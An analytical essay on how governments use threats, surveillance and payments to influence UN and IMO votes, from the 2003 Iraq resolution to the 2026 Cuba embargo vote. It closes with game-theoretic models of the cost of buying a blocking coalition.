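On 22 February, a reporter pointed out to Bush that only four countries had spoken in favour (The White House, 2003). These were the three sponsors and Bulgaria. The sponsors could not count on China, France, Germany, Russia or Syria, which left Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. The sponsors needed five of these six to reach nine votes, so any two could defeat the draft by abstaining.

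### What the six could gain or lose

The last column below draws on British records and diaries from 9 to 12 March, which the Iraq Inquiry published.

| Member | At stake with the United States | Latest sign of its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | An unsigned free trade agreement | President Ricardo Lagos told Bush no |
| Mexico | A hoped-for agreement on migration | President Vicente Fox gave Bush no answer |
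| Pakistan | Aid and relief from sanctions | Britain hoped for a yes, Washington was unsure |
| Angola | Development aid | Britain thought its president "solid" |
| Cameroon | Duty-free access to the US market | Told Britain it would support the draft |
| Guinea | Duty-free access to the US market | Britain thought it "reasonably secure" |

Chile had agreed the terms of its trade deal in December 2002. Bush privately told the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar, that Lagos should know a negative attitude could endanger the deal's ratification. He added that Angola could lose money from the Millennium Account, an American aid fund. Salon (2007) quotes these remarks from a translation of the Spanish record. Angola can't have been receiving money from the fund at the time, because Congress did not create it until January 2004.

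It is less clear what anyone told Chile directly. Heraldo Muñoz, a minister in Lagos's government at the time, told openDemocracy that there was no evidence of pressure that spelled out the consequences of a refusal. In September 2007 Muñoz, by then Chile's UN ambassador, confirmed that Washington had made clear the trade agreement was at risk, according to MercoPress' *Chile confirms US trade threat in run-up to Iraq war* (2007). The next year he spoke to Democracy Now! of "nuanced warnings" and cited the Spanish record, which had become public around the time of his 2007 statement. His 2007 and 2008 accounts may therefore rest partly on that record. Even without a warning, Lagos would have seen that an unsigned agreement was vulnerable.

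Cameroon and Guinea could sell many goods duty-free in the United States under the African Growth and Opportunity Act. The act excludes countries that undermine American foreign policy interests, so the United States had a legal ground for withdrawing the benefit. Angola did not yet have it. Kuziemko and Werker cite a press report that the United States promised "rich rewards" to elected members for their support. Baroness Amos, a British minister who visited the presidents of all three African members, warned on 4 March that press stories about "inducements" made it harder for them to vote yes. She thought a yes was possible, but none of the three would commit to it, and all would have preferred to abstain rather than choose between the United States and France.

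France was lobbying the same governments. Its foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, toured the three African capitals, and President Jacques Chirac told Ricardo Lagos of Chile that the African votes were "in the bag". The British prime minister, Tony Blair, was counting on the same votes, so either one side had misread the African presidents or the presidents were encouraging both.

Fox wanted an agreement that would let more Mexicans work legally in the United States, but talks had stalled after the September 2001 attacks. Bush told Blair on 9 March that he was putting "enormous pressure" on Mexico and twisting Lagos's arm, according to the diary of Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell. President Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan had already received aid and relief from sanctions for siding with Washington against the Taliban. Blair believed that Musharraf supported the draft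 but would find a yes vote difficult at home.

### Listening in on the delegations

On 31 January 2003 Frank Koza, an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), sent a memo about a "surge" in surveillance of Council members. He asked for their voting plans, negotiating positions and "alliances/ dependencies", according to CBS News' *U.S. Snooped On U.N. Members*. A buyer of votes can use voting plans to tell which governments are worth paying, and information about dependencies would help it decide what to offer or threaten.

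The memo was leaked to The Observer. Its report, which the Mail & Guardian carried as *US dirty tricks to win vote on Iraq war* (2003), described the interception of diplomats' emails and home and office telephones. Washington had also asked GCHQ, the British listening agency, to help. Statewatch's *GCHQ Iraq War Bugging Operations (Links)* records that Britain later dropped its prosecution of Katharine Gun, a GCHQ employee. CBS News lists the six undecided members as the targets, but the memo's text in Scoop's *Rice Authorized National Security Agency To Spy On UN Security Council* names Bulgaria instead of Mexico and asks for extra attention to Pakistan. Bulgaria's ambassador called the surveillance a badge of honour (CBS News).

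The memo shows that American officials wanted to know how members meant to vote, but not that they used this information to make offers. Even with the surveillance, the allies had no reliable count. On 9 March Blair told Lagos that he thought he had eight votes, while his own staff counted seven. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's UN ambassador, later told the Iraq Inquiry that he had been sure of only four, no more than the number of declared supporters.

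Intercepts may have been of little use on Chile, where Lagos alone made the decision. In *El «NO» de Ricardo Lagos a la invasión a Irak en 2003*, Bywaters draws on interviews to argue that Lagos made up his mind a month before telling Washington. If so, most of the lobbying of Chile came too late. But Lagos kept negotiating, and according to Campbell, he told Blair on 10 March that he was "eighty per cent there". He may have decided to refuse the American draft while remaining open to one with a slower timetable.

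### Why the votes did not come

Public opinion made a yes vote politically risky. In late February Blair and Aznar discussed the obstacles to a Mexican yes vote, which included a tradition of non-intervention, strong anti-American nationalism and Fox's lack of a majority in Congress. But hostile opinion can't fully explain the missing votes, because most voters in Spain opposed the war too and Aznar still co-sponsored the draft.

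The British government blamed France, but the votes were missing before Chirac said on television on 10 March that France would vote no "regardless of the circumstances". On 9 March Blair's foreign policy adviser, David Manning, told Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, that they were still short of nine and that Chile and Mexico would probably abstain. Lagos had also already told Blair before Chirac's statement that strong French opposition would make it hard for Chile to join what would be a token vote.

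The British and US governments also had a motive to exaggerate the effect of Chirac's statement. On 11 March Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, and Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, discussed how they might explain abandoning a vote if they had nine votes but faced a veto. Powell suggested that they "blame Paris and leave". French diplomats protested that Chirac had been talking only about the draft then under discussion.

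The announced veto probably made it easier for the six to abstain, since their abstentions would no longer be the only thing stopping the resolution. Lagos had wanted France to take that responsibility. According to *Chilean Diplomat's Book Critiques Washington's Rush to War*, Upside Down World's review of Muñoz's memoir, Lagos complained to Chirac that Chile would suffer far more than France for opposing the United States. France announced its veto two days later.

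The undecided members also coordinated. Greenstock reported that they were "constantly cross-checking with each other", and Lagos agreed to discuss Blair's proposals with Fox. If Pakistan and the three African members had voted yes, the sponsors would have had eight votes, and either Chile or Mexico could have supplied the ninth. Each would then have had a reason to strike a deal before the other did, because a tenth vote was worth much less. By staying together, Chile and Mexico avoided competing for a deal, and neither had to be the country that let the resolution pass. Coordination helps explain how the undecided members resisted pressure, but it explains less about why they wanted to. It could also have helped the sponsors, since Blair's office believed that winning Chile would probably win Mexico.

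Doubt about the weapons evidence explains more of the failure. Bywaters reports that Lagos found the evidence inconsistent and thought the war inevitable. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council he had no indication that Iraq had resumed nuclear activities. Two days later Hans Blix, who led the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons, reminded Greenstock that his inspectors still had no clear evidence that Iraq had any. Greenstock later judged that most members would have opposed force on almost any timetable unless inspectors had found an active chemical or biological weapon.

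But few members thought that Iraq was cooperating fully. They disagreed over whether its failures justified war before the inspectors had finished, so Chile and Mexico asked for more time. According to John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the UN, Lagos wanted 45 days and a second Council decision. Bush's memoir says that Lagos talked of two or three more weeks. Manning argued that waiting another ten days, or until the end of the month, would be "a small price to pay" for nine votes. Blair proposed tests that Iraq could pass quickly to show its good faith, but Bush would not delay the invasion long enough to satisfy Chile.

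More time would have been a concession on the resolution itself, not a side payment. Aid could not easily replace it, because more time would have let governments see better evidence before they voted. But the case doesn't prove that the votes could not be bought. The clearest evidence of American pressure concerns benefits that Chile and Angola already expected, and no public document shows Lagos or Fox turning down a large new offer. Bush also had little reason to offer much. On 10 March he told Blair that the resolution was "for the benefit of Great Britain", and he was ready to invade without it.

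### Nine votes and a certain veto

Once France was certain to veto the resolution, its sponsors could no longer get it adopted with nine votes, but nine votes would still show that most of the Council supported them. Blair needed that support to win a House of Commons vote on sending British troops, and he told the Dutch prime minister that a majority with a French veto would be "almost as good" as an adopted resolution.

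Blair saw value in winning nine votes even if a permanent member then vetoed the resolution. Straw, his foreign secretary, came to disagree, and thought that outcome could leave Britain worse off than not holding a vote. On 11 March he advised Blair not to call a vote without nine votes and certainty that nobody would veto. He argued that a veto would leave a formal rejection as the Council's last word and make Britain look as though it were defying the UN's own rules. His officials added that international law did not recognise an "unreasonable veto".

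A majority that will persuade parliaments and voters is harder to buy than one that only has to adopt a resolution. If no permanent member vetoes it, a resolution with nine votes passes even if everyone knows that the sponsors paid for one of them. But the majority becomes much less persuasive once parliaments and voters learn of the payment. Blair saw this problem on 3 March, when he told Campbell that France would worry less about vetoing the draft if people thought the sponsors had bullied members into a majority.

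British diplomats reported that France wanted to keep the sponsors below nine votes so that it would not have to use its veto. Failing that, it wanted Russia and China to veto with it. France therefore benefited from every vote withheld from the sponsors, even though it could block the draft alone.

The sponsors might have isolated France by buying a Russian abstention, though this would not have removed the French veto. Roderic Lyne, the British ambassador in Moscow, thought Russia would abstain only if France changed its position, the draft changed substantially, or the United States offered a deal good enough to outweigh the disadvantages of splitting from France. Lyne wrote that Washington had missed Russian hints of a "price tag" since 2001 and had now left it too late.

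### What happened to the six afterwards

Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, signed Chile's trade agreement in June 2003, about three months after Lagos told Bush no and six months after the two sides had settled the terms. According to an advocacy group's memo from that May, carried by Scoop, the White House blamed the delay on slow translation, while trade officials admitted disappointment with Chile's conduct in the Council. Bush had signed a similar agreement in May with Singapore, which supported the war. The delay looks like a mild punishment, although translation may have accounted for some of it.

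Lagos also replaced Chile's UN ambassador, Juan Gabriel Valdés, with Muñoz, who had studied with Rice. Scoop's *Chile and US Relationship Grows Increasingly Close*, a commentary critical of the move, says that Lagos gave in to American pressure and that the unratified trade agreement was used as leverage. If that is right, Chile's refusal led to its ambassador's removal and a delay of a few months.

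Mexico did not get its migration agreement, but those talks had stalled long before the dispute over Iraq. A remark in The Washington Post's *US Heavily Pressed Allies On War, Book Says* (2008) describes Bush as "furious with Fox" but only "truly disappointed with Lagos". Cameroon and Guinea kept their trade preferences, and Angola gained them at the end of 2003. In June Bush promised Pakistan $3 billion in aid over five years, but Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda is enough to explain that.

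None of the six suffered as Yemen had after voting against the 1990 war resolution. They had not cast a recorded vote against the United States, which soon needed their support for resolutions on the occupation of Iraq. All six kept their Council seats until at least the end of 2003. Muñoz said the threats of reprisals were short-lived because Washington turned to Chile, Mexico and others for help with rebuilding Iraq.

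## Threats and punishment for unwelcome votes

The United States gave up nothing when Bush privately warned that Chile could lose its trade agreement over a negative attitude. A government that offers money for a vote has to pay if the offer is accepted. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a government making a threat loses something only if the other side refuses and it carries the threat out. Whether a government's threats work therefore depends less on its budget than on whether others believe them.

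Voting as it likes is worth something to a government, perhaps in approval at home or good relations with another state. Call that value *v*, the loss from a punishment *L*, and the government's own estimate of the chance of punishment *p*. The threat should work if

*pL* > *v*.

If voting its own way is worth $10 million to a government and punishment would cost it $50 million, the government gives in once it thinks the chance of punishment is above 20 percent. In Carter and Stone's data on the UN General Assembly, punishment followed only 4.6 percent of votes against the United States. At that rate, a government would give in only if the loss were almost 22 times what the vote is worth to it.

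Punishing a government can't change a vote it has already cast, so the sender gains only if governments raise their estimates of *p* for later votes. Suppose a sender wants 20 later votes that would cost $10 million each to buy. It could instead punish one government, at a cost to itself of $30 million, and frighten the others:

Paying: 20 votes × $10 million = $200 million

Punishing once: $30 million ÷ 20 votes = $1.5 million a vote

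The saving disappears if too many governments defy the threat. If five of the 20 voted the wrong way and the sender punished them all, it would spend $180 million to get 15 votes, or $12 million each.

A state that cuts off aid saves money but loses whatever the aid was buying, such as a military base or help against terrorism. Visas, port access and licences for AI chips also make convenient threats, because the state can withdraw them at any time.

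### Yemen's no in 1990

Yemen, the only Arab state on the Security Council in 1990, voted against the war resolution of 29 November, a week after the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited Sanaa to ask for its support. Soon after the vote, an American official told Yemen's ambassador, Abdullah al-Ashtal, that it was the most expensive no vote he would ever cast. Accounts differ on which official said this. Within days, Washington stopped most of its aid to Yemen, a programme usually estimated at $70 million.

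In September, Saudi Arabia ended Yemenis' right to live and work in the kingdom without a Saudi sponsor, and hundreds of thousands had left before the Council voted in November. Roughly 800,000 went home in all, which did Yemen far more harm than losing American aid. Many retellings link the expulsions to Yemen's no vote, but Saudi Arabia was already punishing Yemen's whole position on Iraq, including its abstention on sanctions in August. The early expulsions may have made the no vote easier, because Saudi Arabia had already used its strongest threat.

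Yemen only partly changed how it voted afterwards. In March and April 1991 it abstained on Resolutions 686 and 687, which set terms for ending the Gulf War. Two days after the second, it voted against Resolution 688, which condemned Iraq's repression of its own people, including the Kurds.

It is unclear whether Yemen's punishment frightened other governments. Journalists and campaigners were still retelling the story in early 2003, when the United States needed votes for its second Iraq resolution. Neither Chile nor Mexico agreed to vote yes, but both preferred abstaining to voting no, and neither wanted to be alone. The memory of Yemen might help explain their behavior, although both had plenty of other reasons for caution.

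### The Jerusalem vote of 2017

In December 2017 President Donald Trump recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The United States vetoed a Security Council draft resolution against the decision, and the General Assembly took up a similar one. The day before the Assembly voted, Trump complained that countries took American money, sometimes billions of dollars, and then voted against the United States. "Let them vote against us," he said. "We'll save a lot." Nikki Haley, his ambassador to the UN, said the United States would be "taking names".

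The resolution passed easily on 21 December. The Assembly also votes on Jerusalem every autumn, which provides a rough comparison.

| Vote on Jerusalem | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly resolution, 30 November 2017 | 151 | 6 | 9 |
| After Trump's threat, 21 December 2017 | 128 | 9 | 35 |
| Yearly resolution, 30 November 2018 | 148 | 11 | 14 |

Support fell by 23 votes in three weeks and had mostly returned a year later, so the threat may have moved a fair number of governments from yes to abstention. However, the yearly resolution criticises Israel's control of the city, while the December one rebuked the United States, and some US allies might have abstained from the December vote even if no aid had been at stake.

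Haley later sent reception invitations to the 64 other countries that had not voted yes. The threatened cuts were less evident. Afghanistan, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Pakistan all voted yes, and all received large amounts of American aid. In February 2018 the United States signed an agreement to raise Jordan's aid from $1 billion to $1.275 billion a year. Jordan's cooperation on security in the Middle East mattered more to Washington than its vote in the Assembly, and Jordan's government could probably see that. Jordan had also voted the same way as 127 other governments.

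The United States did suspend most of its security aid to Pakistan two weeks after the vote, but gave Pakistan's failure to act against militants as the reason. American officials had complained about this failure for years, so the vote is at most a small part of the explanation.

### The shipping fee

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping. Each of its 176 members has one vote. Its Net-Zero Framework would charge large ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a set limit and pay the money into a fund run by the agency. The direct cost to the United States would be small, about $15 per American a year by 2030, according to Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* They think Washington's main objection is that the US Treasury would neither collect nor spend the tax.

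In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the framework. The IMO's environment committee approved it anyway, by 63 votes to 16. Adoption required a second vote in October.

On 10 October, three members of Trump's cabinet published a list of penalties they were considering for countries that supported the fee. The penalties included barring ships from American ports, charging them extra to dock, restricting visas for their crews and imposing sanctions on officials. On 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year, and the committee agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

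The vote was close enough for the threats to have decided it. If four governments had voted no instead of yes, the motion would have tied and failed. The threatened penalties were also much more specific in October than in April, and they targeted shipping, where small states with large registered fleets had the most to lose. Since the framework was not adopted, the United States didn't have to carry out any of the threats.

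But the committee was also voting on an easier question, because a government could support a year's delay without rejecting the framework it had backed in April. Greece and Cyprus, which abstained even though the European Union supported the fee, have large shipping industries that would suffer from American port charges. Many Greek shipowners also disliked the framework itself, so the two governments may have been responding to shipowners as much as to American pressure.

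Delaying the fee was in one respect harder than voting it down, because postponement needed a simple majority while adoption needed two thirds of the votes cast. Against 49 votes in favour, 25 noes would have defeated adoption, fewer than half the 57 votes cast for delay. Some of those who voted for delay presumably preferred not to go on record against the fee.

A year later the committee put off the decision again. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the meeting ended on 4 December without the special session that adoption required. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that delegates instead agreed to base talks in April 2027 on a weaker text that would not make ships comply before 2030. One option in the text, an idea from a group that includes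 Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let shipowners invest in projects that cut emissions.

American threats may still have had an effect in December 2026 without anyone repeating them, but there is less evidence for this than for their influence in 2025. Carbon Brief attributes the deadlock largely to oil-producing countries, which had their own reasons to oppose the fee, and the threats ABC News describes were made in 2025.

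### The Cuba embargo vote of 2026

Almost every year since 1992, the General Assembly has adopted a resolution calling on the United States to end its trade embargo on Cuba. The resolution has no legal force. On 28 October 2026 it passed by 130 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. The last column below counts the rest of the UN's 193 members.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
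| November 2017 | 191 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| October 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| July 2026, on reopening the debate | 136 | 9 | 30 | 18 |
| October 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) understates the fall, since 137 countries voted yes in 1996. Euronews' *Support for UN vote to end US embargo on Cuba falls* (2026) more accurately calls it a 30-year low. Support was even lower in the first years, starting with 59 yes votes in 1992.

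Cuba lost 35 yes votes between October 2025 and October 2026. Noes rose by ten, abstentions by 13 and members not voting by 12, so most of the change stopped short of outright opposition. American diplomats had asked for this as a second best. The State Department told them in a cable of 2 October 2025 that noes were preferable but "abstentions or absent/not voting are also useful", according to a Reuters report in The Citizen, *Citing Cuban fighters in Ukraine, US urges allies to shun Havana*. Some absences have other causes, such as unpaid UN dues.

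That first cable relied on persuasion, and Reuters quoted no threat from it. It conceded that years of arguments about human rights and the legality of the embargo had failed, and gave diplomats a new argument, that up to 5,000 Cubans were fighting for Russia in Ukraine. Support fell by 22 votes that month. Bruno Rodríguez, Cuba's foreign minister, blamed a pressure campaign and said he had heard about it mainly from European governments. According to Newsday, the State Department didn't deny the campaign and replied that Cuba did not deserve the backing of America's democratic allies. The war in Ukraine could have been enough reason for European governments to withdraw their support.

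The cable of 1 July 2026 was more menacing. Cuba had asked the Assembly for an extra debate on the embargo, and the United States wanted to prevent it. *The Rubio Cable on Cuba* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes instructions to tell Cuba's traditional supporters that the United States would be "listening very closely" to their speeches, and to discourage remarks that "might create friction in our bilateral relationships". This is good evidence of a threat, but a vague one, and it concerned what governments said in the debate. In the cable, the United States asked them to vote against holding the debate on the grounds that it wasted time and money.

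On 21 October 2026 Rodríguez accused Washington of threatening other governments with sanctions, punitive tariffs, an end to cooperation programmes, visa refusals and interference in their elections (Xinhua's *Cuban FM slams U.S. strong-arm diplomacy ahead of key UN vote* (2026)). He showed reporters documents that he said proved it. He also said that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had sometimes applied the pressure in person, according to Arab News' *Top Cuban diplomat accuses US of threatening countries that vote with Cuba* (2026). Rodríguez was about to lose votes and had a strong motive to blame threats, but the July cable makes his general accusation believable, though it doesn't support each specific claim.

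Governments had also seen Trump announce in January that he would impose tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba with oil. The warning effectively cut off the island's fuel, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out*. The United States had also just seized the president of Venezuela, Cuba's main supplier, so the tariff threat was not the only cause. It would still have made a warning about a vote easier to believe.

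Several governments had other reasons to change sides. Trinidad and Tobago voted no, but its prime minister, Kamla Persad-Bissessar, had said in February that her country would not support a dictatorship in Cuba (Delgado, 2026, *Countries Shift Stance, Leaving Cuban Regime with 35 Fewer UN Backers*). Chile and Honduras abstained after electing conservative presidents in late 2025. For these reasons, Cuba would probably have lost some votes even without any threat.

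Guyana and Jamaica, which also abstained, are harder to classify. Both had recently made agreements with Washington about migrants the United States was deporting. Guyana and Trinidad also belong to the Shield of the Americas, an American-backed group whose members promised in September to coordinate more closely in international bodies. The Dominican Republic Post's *Did U.S. Pressure Split The Caribbean On Cuba Embargo Vote?* (2026) notes that none of this proves a deal over Cuba. The agreements gave both countries something to lose, but they could equally show that the two were already moving closer to Washington.

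Shared views do not explain the whole fall well. Power cuts and shortages in Cuba became much worse during 2026, which should have made an appeal to end the embargo more popular. A vote on a non-binding resolution that always passes is also worth little to most governments (*v* is small, in the terms used above), so even a vague threat could be enough to change it.

Some governments tried to make themselves harder to identify. In the July debate, the Group of 77, the Non-Aligned Movement, the African Group and several other blocs spoke for their members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Resumes Debate on Ending Cuban Embargo*. Consortium News' *Washington Fails to Block Cuba-Embargo Debate at UN* (2026) suggests that members may have done this to avoid American retaliation. Each member still has to vote under its own name. Haiti, which delivered the Caribbean Community's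 appeal for Cuba in July, abstained in October.

### When pressure fails

The United States lost the Cuba vote by 113 votes, but its campaign succeeded if its aim was to reduce the number of yes votes, as the 2025 cable said. The Jerusalem vote was similar. Threats can move dozens of votes without changing the result when the majority is large.

The IMO's approval of the shipping framework in April 2025 is a better example of failure, because 63 governments ignored an explicit threat and the proposal passed. However, the threat was vague, and governments could back the framework knowing they would vote again before anything became binding. Washington used the next six months to make its threat more frightening.

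In November 2026 the United States also tried and failed to weaken UN resolutions that mentioned the rights of women and girls, sexual orientation and gender identity, or the International Criminal Court, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026). The attempt came less than a month after the Cuba vote, so whatever fear that campaign had created did not carry over to every other subject. The attempt may not have tested the effect of threats, however, since countries can lobby over a resolution's wording without making them.

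Judging threats by their famous failures probably makes them look less effective than they are. When a private threat works, the government changes its vote and keeps its aid, so reporters have nothing to notice. Failed threats and public ones are easier to see. Some public threats, such as Trump's in 2017, may have been aimed at American voters as much as at foreign governments.

### Proving that a penalty was for a vote

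The strongest evidence of a threat is a law that sets the penalty in advance. Two American laws from the 1990s bar the United States from funding any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. On 31 October 2011 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States, which supplied 22 percent of UNESCO's budget, stopped paying at once.

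The threat was credible because the laws gave the president no way to waive the penalty, but it still failed. The penalty fell on UNESCO as a whole, so each government that voted yes bore only a small share of it. In the terms used above, *p* was close to 1 but *L* was small. The laws also prevented Washington from offering to spare UNESCO in return for a compromise.

For most other penalties, the evidence is weaker:

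| Penalty | Evidence that it was for a vote |
|---|---|
| US funding for UNESCO, 2011 | Required by law |
| US aid to Yemen, 1990 | An official's reported remark, and timing |
| Delay to Chile's trade agreement, 2003 | Trade officials' reported disappointment, and timing |
| US security aid to Pakistan, 2018 | Timing only, and Washington gave another reason |
| Saudi expulsion of Yemeni workers, 1990 | None for the November vote, which came later |

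An aid cut or delayed agreement soon after a vote is weak evidence of punishment by itself, because governments do both for many reasons and a country that votes against the United States often has other disputes with it. An official's statement is better evidence, but only if it links the particular penalty to the particular vote. American warnings to India before the IAEA Board's 2006 vote on Iran made that link, but India voted yes, so there was no punishment to observe.

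## What it costs to buy a blocking coalition

A government that wants to stop a finding by paying for votes needs to know how many votes to buy. In a body of *n* members where adoption takes *q* yes votes, a finding fails once *n* − *q* + 1 members withhold theirs. If only one government is buying and every vote costs *v*, blocking costs

(*n* − *q* + 1)*v*.

As with threats, *v* is how much a government values voting as it likes. If the finding fails, the government may suffer a loss θ, such as less protection against a neighbour's weapons. Whatever the result, it may also suffer a loss *c* from being seen to vote no, such as lower approval at home. A buyer who simply offers money for a no vote has to cover both, so *v* = θ + *c*.

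If a finding needs 18 yes votes from a 35-member body (*q* = 18), a buyer must secure 18 members to block it, which costs $180 million at $10 million each. If *q* = 24, the buyer needs only 12, for $120 million. The buyer pays less if some members would have withheld their votes anyway. When the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, 19 of its 35 members voted yes and 16 did not. If the finding had needed a fixed 18 yes votes, buying two of the yes voters would have blocked it, for $20 million. The Board actually counts only yes and no votes, so Iran's supporters would have had to switch eight votes from yes to no, for $80 million.

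### Paying only for decisive votes

A buyer can sometimes pay far less than this. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes a buyer who promises each member a large payment, due only if that member's vote is decisive. The buyer in the model wants a proposal to pass, but the argument applies equally to a buyer who wants to block a finding.

Suppose all 35 members want a finding adopted, *q* is 18, and each member would lose $10 million if it failed. No member cares how its own vote looks, so *c* is zero. The buyer offers every member $1 for voting no, plus $10 million if that vote is decisive, which happens when exactly 17 others also vote no. The table shows what one member gains or loses.

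| Other members voting no | If it votes yes | If it votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | Finding passes: $0 | Finding passes: +$1 |
| Exactly 17 | Finding passes: $0 | Finding fails: −$10 million + $10 million + $1 = +$1 |
| 18 or more | Finding fails: −$10 million | Finding fails: −$10 million + $1 |

Voting no leaves the member a dollar better off in every row, so all 35 vote no. Because no single member could have changed the result by voting yes, the buyer owes $35 in total. The members lose $350 million between them. Promising each other beforehand to vote yes wouldn't have prevented this, because each member would still gain a dollar by breaking its word.

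An official who could decide alone would have demanded the full $10 million, so the larger body is cheaper to buy. The buyer needs to approach only 19 members, because when 19 vote no, none of their votes is decisive.

The scheme works only if the buyer can see how everyone voted and make each payment depend on the whole count. Dal Bó shows that a buyer that can promise money only for a member's own no vote, or only for the finding's failure, must fully compensate a coalition just large enough to block the finding. That brings the price back to 18θ, or $180 million.

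Members also must not care about their own recorded votes. If they do, the buyer can pay all *n* members *c* each and keep the promise of θ for decisive votes, or it can pay a bare blocking coalition in full. It will choose the smaller of

*nc* and (*n* − *q* + 1)(θ + *c*).

With θ at $10 million and *c* at $2 million, Dal Bó's scheme costs $70 million and the flat price comes to $216 million. If *c* rises to $20 million, the scheme costs $700 million and the flat price comes to $540 million, so the buyer would pay the flat price instead. Dal Bó's scheme therefore saves the most when governments care a lot about the result and very little about how their votes look.

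The scheme fails if the buyer needs every member, because each vote is then decisive and the buyer has to pay every large sum it promised. A blocker needs every member under reverse consensus, where a finding stands unless all members vote to reject it. Blocking would cost $350 million in the example above, even with *c* at zero. The scheme works in a body that adopts findings only by unanimity. One no vote is enough to block a finding there, so the buyer can make the offer to two members and neither vote will be decisive.

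A buyer can also need every persuadable member under an ordinary voting rule. In September 2026, up to 17 members of the IAEA Board sponsored or co-sponsored the resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council, and three voted against it. If none of those 20 would have changed its vote at any price, and adoption had required a fixed 18 yes votes, a blocker would have had to keep all 15 other members from voting yes, so each of them would have been decisive.

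Dal Bó considers two ways for members to protect themselves. If they can make binding agreements, they can require those who sell their votes to pay those who vote against the buyer, which can raise the price of a vote as high as the members like. Members could also have the right to switch to a unanimity rule after hearing the offers, so that the buyer needs every vote. The buyer could then no longer win for almost nothing, but the price may not rise much, because if changing the rule takes every member's consent, the buyer only has to pay one member θ to refuse.

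Members might also doubt that the buyer would keep such large promises. In the example, it would owe $180 million if exactly 18 members voted no. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2000), an earlier version of the paper, assumes that members ignore offers that add up to more than the buyer stands to gain. Under this assumption, a buyer can still win a committee of three for almost nothing if every offer is public and its gain exceeds the combined losses of any two members. A buyer can therefore pay less if members think it is rich, whereas in most markets looking rich raises the price.

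### Paying more members than necessary

A buyer can also save money without making payments depend on how others vote. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, start with a committee of three in which the buyer needs two votes. When their model is applied to a buyer who wants to block a finding, each member would lose something if the finding failed. Only that member knows how much, and any amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, even if the members settle on the voting pattern that is worst for the buyer.

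Suppose a buyer pays two members to vote no. Each is decisive whenever the other votes no, so a member with a loss close to 1 won't accept less than 1. The buyer therefore pays 2 in total.

Now suppose it offers all three the same amount. A member's no matters only if exactly one of the other two votes no. If members vote no when their loss is below some cutoff *x*, the chance of that is 2*x*(1 − *x*). For a member whose loss is exactly *x*, the expected cost of voting no is

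*x* × 2*x*(1 − *x*) = 2*x*²(1 − *x*).

That cost is highest when *x* is 2/3, where it equals 8/27. If the buyer offers slightly more, a member at the cutoff does better by accepting, whatever the cutoff is, so no pattern in which some members refuse can last. All three therefore vote no. Three payments of 8/27 total 8/9, less than half the cost of buying two votes.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the cheapest plan pays at least about 50 percent more members than the buyer needs, or everyone if the body is too small for that. The more members differ in what they stand to lose, the more of them it pays to buy, and if they differ enough the buyer should pay them all. For 35 members with losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives these totals:

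| Adoption threshold | Noes needed | Pay only that many | Pay all 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 18 | 18 | 18 | 2.4 |
| *q* = 24 | 12 | 12 | 1.7 |

If the largest possible loss is $20 million, so that the average is $10 million, paying everyone costs $48 million with *q* = 18 and $34 million with *q* = 24.

The discount depends on members knowing that the buyer has made offers to the others. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier draft by Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), shows that it disappears if the offers are private. The buyer could then tell each member that it was paying everyone while secretly paying only as many as it needed. Members would expect this, treat their votes as decisive and hold out for the full price. The draft's example is Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who went to prison for jury tampering. Hoffa's people approached as many jurors as they could, offered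 surprisingly little and made little effort to hide it. Louis-Sidois and Musolff think Hoffa wanted jurors to believe that the jury was already bought.

### A rival with money

A blocker may face another government that will spend up to *W* to get the finding adopted. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two competing buyers, the second of whom sees the first's offers before making its own.

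Let the blocker go first, and suppose that the members are indifferent and vote for whoever offers more. The blocker pays *m* of them the same amount each. The rival can have the other *n* − *m* for almost nothing. It needs *q* yes votes, so it has to win back

*q* − (*n* − *m*) = *m* − (*n* − *q*)

of the members the blocker has paid. The blocker is safe if that would use up all of *W*, so each payment has to be *W*/(*m* − (*n* − *q*)). The total is

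*mW*/(*m* − (*n* − *q*)).

If the blocker pays a bare coalition of 18 out of 35, the rival can break it by winning back one member and can spend all of *W* on that one. The blocker doesn't know which member the rival will choose, so it has to pay *W* to each of the 18. If the blocker adds a nineteenth member, the rival has to win back two, so each payment falls by half.

| Members the blocker pays | Cost if *q* = 18 | Cost if *q* = 24 |
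|---|---|---|
| 12 | Too few to block | 12*W* |
| 13 | Too few to block | 6.5*W* |
| 18 | 18*W* | 2.57*W* |
| 19 | 9.5*W* | 2.38*W* |
| 26 | 2.89*W* | 1.73*W* |
| 35 | 1.94*W* | 1.46*W* |

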